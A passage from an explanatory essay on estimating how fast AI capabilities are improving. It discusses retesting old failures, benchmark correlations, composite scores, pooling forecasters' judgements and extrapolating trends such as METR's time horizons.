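The length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, as in software, and by about half if it doubles every 20 months, as in driving. Somebody who gave the two equal weight would get 1.8 doublings a year, or about 3.5-fold growth. Like the freelance projects, questions about videos don't suit a measure based on length, because METR found only a weak link between a video's length and its difficulty for AI. METR's estimates are also rough and end in 2025.

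### Retesting old failures

Reweighting requires published scores, but anyone can check whether their impressions are out of date. In July 2024 Mollick (quoted in Willison, 2024) advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI can "definitely not do today but which it can almost do", and to test each new model on it. His example was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

A useful entry includes the exact prompt and files, the date, the model and product, and what would count as a pass. People who don't write down what counts as a pass may raise their standards as AI improves. If they don't note the product, they may later remember a failure in a free chatbot as a failure of the best agent.

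Retesting from such a list on a schedule counters the hot stove effect. A person then tries a tool as often after a bad start as after a good one, which removes the bias in Denrell's formula. Retesting also reveals real improvement, such as the change in coding agents that Karpathy dates to December 2025.

However, a list of failures can also make AI seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time. A person who tries the task once has an even chance of seeing the model fail and adding the task to the list. If they retest it once with the same model, they have an even chance of crossing it off. A list of such tasks would shrink by about half even though the model hadn't changed.

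Trying each task five times before listing it would mostly prevent this, because a model that succeeds at a task half the time fails five times in a row only about 3% of the time. Running the old model again alongside the new one also helps. A second list, of tasks that AI could already do, would show whether anything had got worse.

Mollick's list is also biased, because it contains only tasks that AI can almost do, which AI is likely to master soonest. This makes it more useful for deciding when to start using AI for a task than for measuring how fast AI is improving. It also samples only one person's tasks, so an editor's list will be mostly about editing. Even for editing, a short list is weak evidence. If a new model passes three of ten items, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 7% to 65%.

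### Profiles and composite scores

A person could see beyond their own work by looking up how AI does at many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness profile, a chart of how far a model performs above or below people at each kind. They suggest choosing the tasks by mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and coding, or by what people use AI for.

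Mental abilities fit into ten to twenty categories, but a model that scores highly on memory may not be useful at work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there are far too many for one chart. One official list has 232 work activities, and another has about 14,000 skills. Records of what people use AI for always lag behind what it can do, because people take time to start using its new abilities.

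A profile of practical skills would best help an editor who wants to know how AI is doing at other jobs. Morris and colleagues offer a method for making profiles, but no finished ones. Of the five tasks in their example chart, only the mathematics contest and the visual puzzles described earlier have real results. The researchers also acknowledge that profiles might confuse users, and that a model's profile may not match that of a product with search and other tools.

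Composite scores are easier to find. Epoch AI's general index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It covers a long period because it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. But a specialised model that is excellent in its own field can score low on it, and two models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly at real work, as with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

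A composite score, or a person's experience with a narrow set of tasks, is a better guide to other tasks when scores on different tests correlate strongly. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 within categories such as mathematics or coding, and nearly as high between categories, at 0.68. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, using scores from 96 model versions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and concludes that many of these tests measure the same thing.

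If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model's position on one test predicts its position on another with a typical error of √(1 − r²) standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two tests. With no correlation the error is 1. At a correlation of 0.79 it is 0.61, and at 0.95 it would be 0.31. A programmer who finds that a new model is far better than its rivals at code therefore has good reason to expect it to be better at other things, but could easily be wrong about any one of them.

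An average of many tests is a better guide. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agent work from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The average of the 11 scores explained 77% of the differences between models, compared with 46% for release date and model size. Summarising the 11 scores as three separate abilities raised this to 81%, but the simple average did better under another family of statistical methods.

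These correlations are weaker evidence about pace than they seem. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate if the models were released over several years. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the drop was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

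More importantly, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gains. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 at coding and 1, 2 and 3 at prose, the correlation is perfect, but coding has improved ten times as fast. The programmer can infer that prose has probably improved too, but not by how much.

Whether the correlation will last depends on why it exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or companies may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second is right, a programmer's experience is a good guide to other fields only while companies keep investing in those fields.

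One component explained about half the variation in that analysis. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good agents but worse at vision and mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, which gives a little support to the second explanation. But the weaker component was only borderline statistically significant.

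All of this concerns tasks that somebody has turned into a test. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three benchmarks of paid work in February 2026. The top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so even "paid work" can mean very different things. In all three, AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It never has to clarify what the client wants, respond to feedback or consider a company's wider plans. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files to make the work more realistic, but its creators also adjusted the tasks to make them harder for AI.

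METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mostly on skills that its benchmarks don't cover. It also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real ones, because companies can cheaply run and score benchmark tasks in training. Correlations between AI's results on tested tasks can't show how well those results predict its progress on untested ones.

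### Pooling judgements and extending trends

People with different jobs can fill some of these gaps for one another, especially if each reports only on work they know. In the invented example at the start, the programmer would estimate the general pace at 30 points and the editor at 7.25. Their average, 18.6, is close to the correct 18.3 only because their errors happen to cancel. With three programmers and one editor, the average would be 24.3.

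It is better to ask the programmer about coding, the editor about writing and an illustrator about image editing. They would report gains of 40, 5 and 10 points, and the equal reference weights would give an average of 18.3 points however many programmers took part.

Adding more people with the same job helps much less. If n people's errors each have a standard deviation of σ and correlate with one another at ρ, the typical error of their average is:

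σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 people's judgements reduces the typical error by 67% if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but by only 22% if the correlation is 0.6.

There is no good evidence yet that pooling people with different task mixes improves AI forecasts. The AI Digest survey is a poor test, because most of its respondents had a background in AI, and a median can't correct an error that most people share. Forecasts from the four professions on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were similar, so pooling them would have changed little.

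The evidence for starting from a measured trend is somewhat better. It comes from the 2022 tournament, where most questions were not about AI, and from the low forecasts for Cybench, which Epoch AI attributes partly to forecasters ignoring the trend.

The trend needs a scale that keeps forecasts below 100%, such as log-odds. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 80.9% in 2025. Another gain of the same size in log-odds would take them to 93.6% by the end of 2026, while the same gain in percentage points would take them to an impossible 106.8%. The log-odds forecast is sensible but was still too slow, since Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026.

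Forecasters also have to decide how much of a trend's history to use. METR (2026) found that its time horizon for software doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but that the recent doubling time was closer to four months. A time horizon of five hours in January 2026 would grow to about 15 hours by December at the slower rate and about 34 at the faster one. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours soon looked too low, but the long-run trend's 15 hours would have been further off. Adjusting a trend by judgement can therefore improve a forecast if the forecaster has a specific reason, such as a recent acceleration.

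The starting point may be uncertain too. For Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, METR (2026) gave a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the seven-month rate, horizons would take about two years to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models' horizons in 2025 fell between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range.

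Most other kinds of work have no comparable record. An editor who wants to extrapolate a trend in AI's editing may have to create such a record by giving each new model the same manuscripts and scoring the results without knowing which model produced them.
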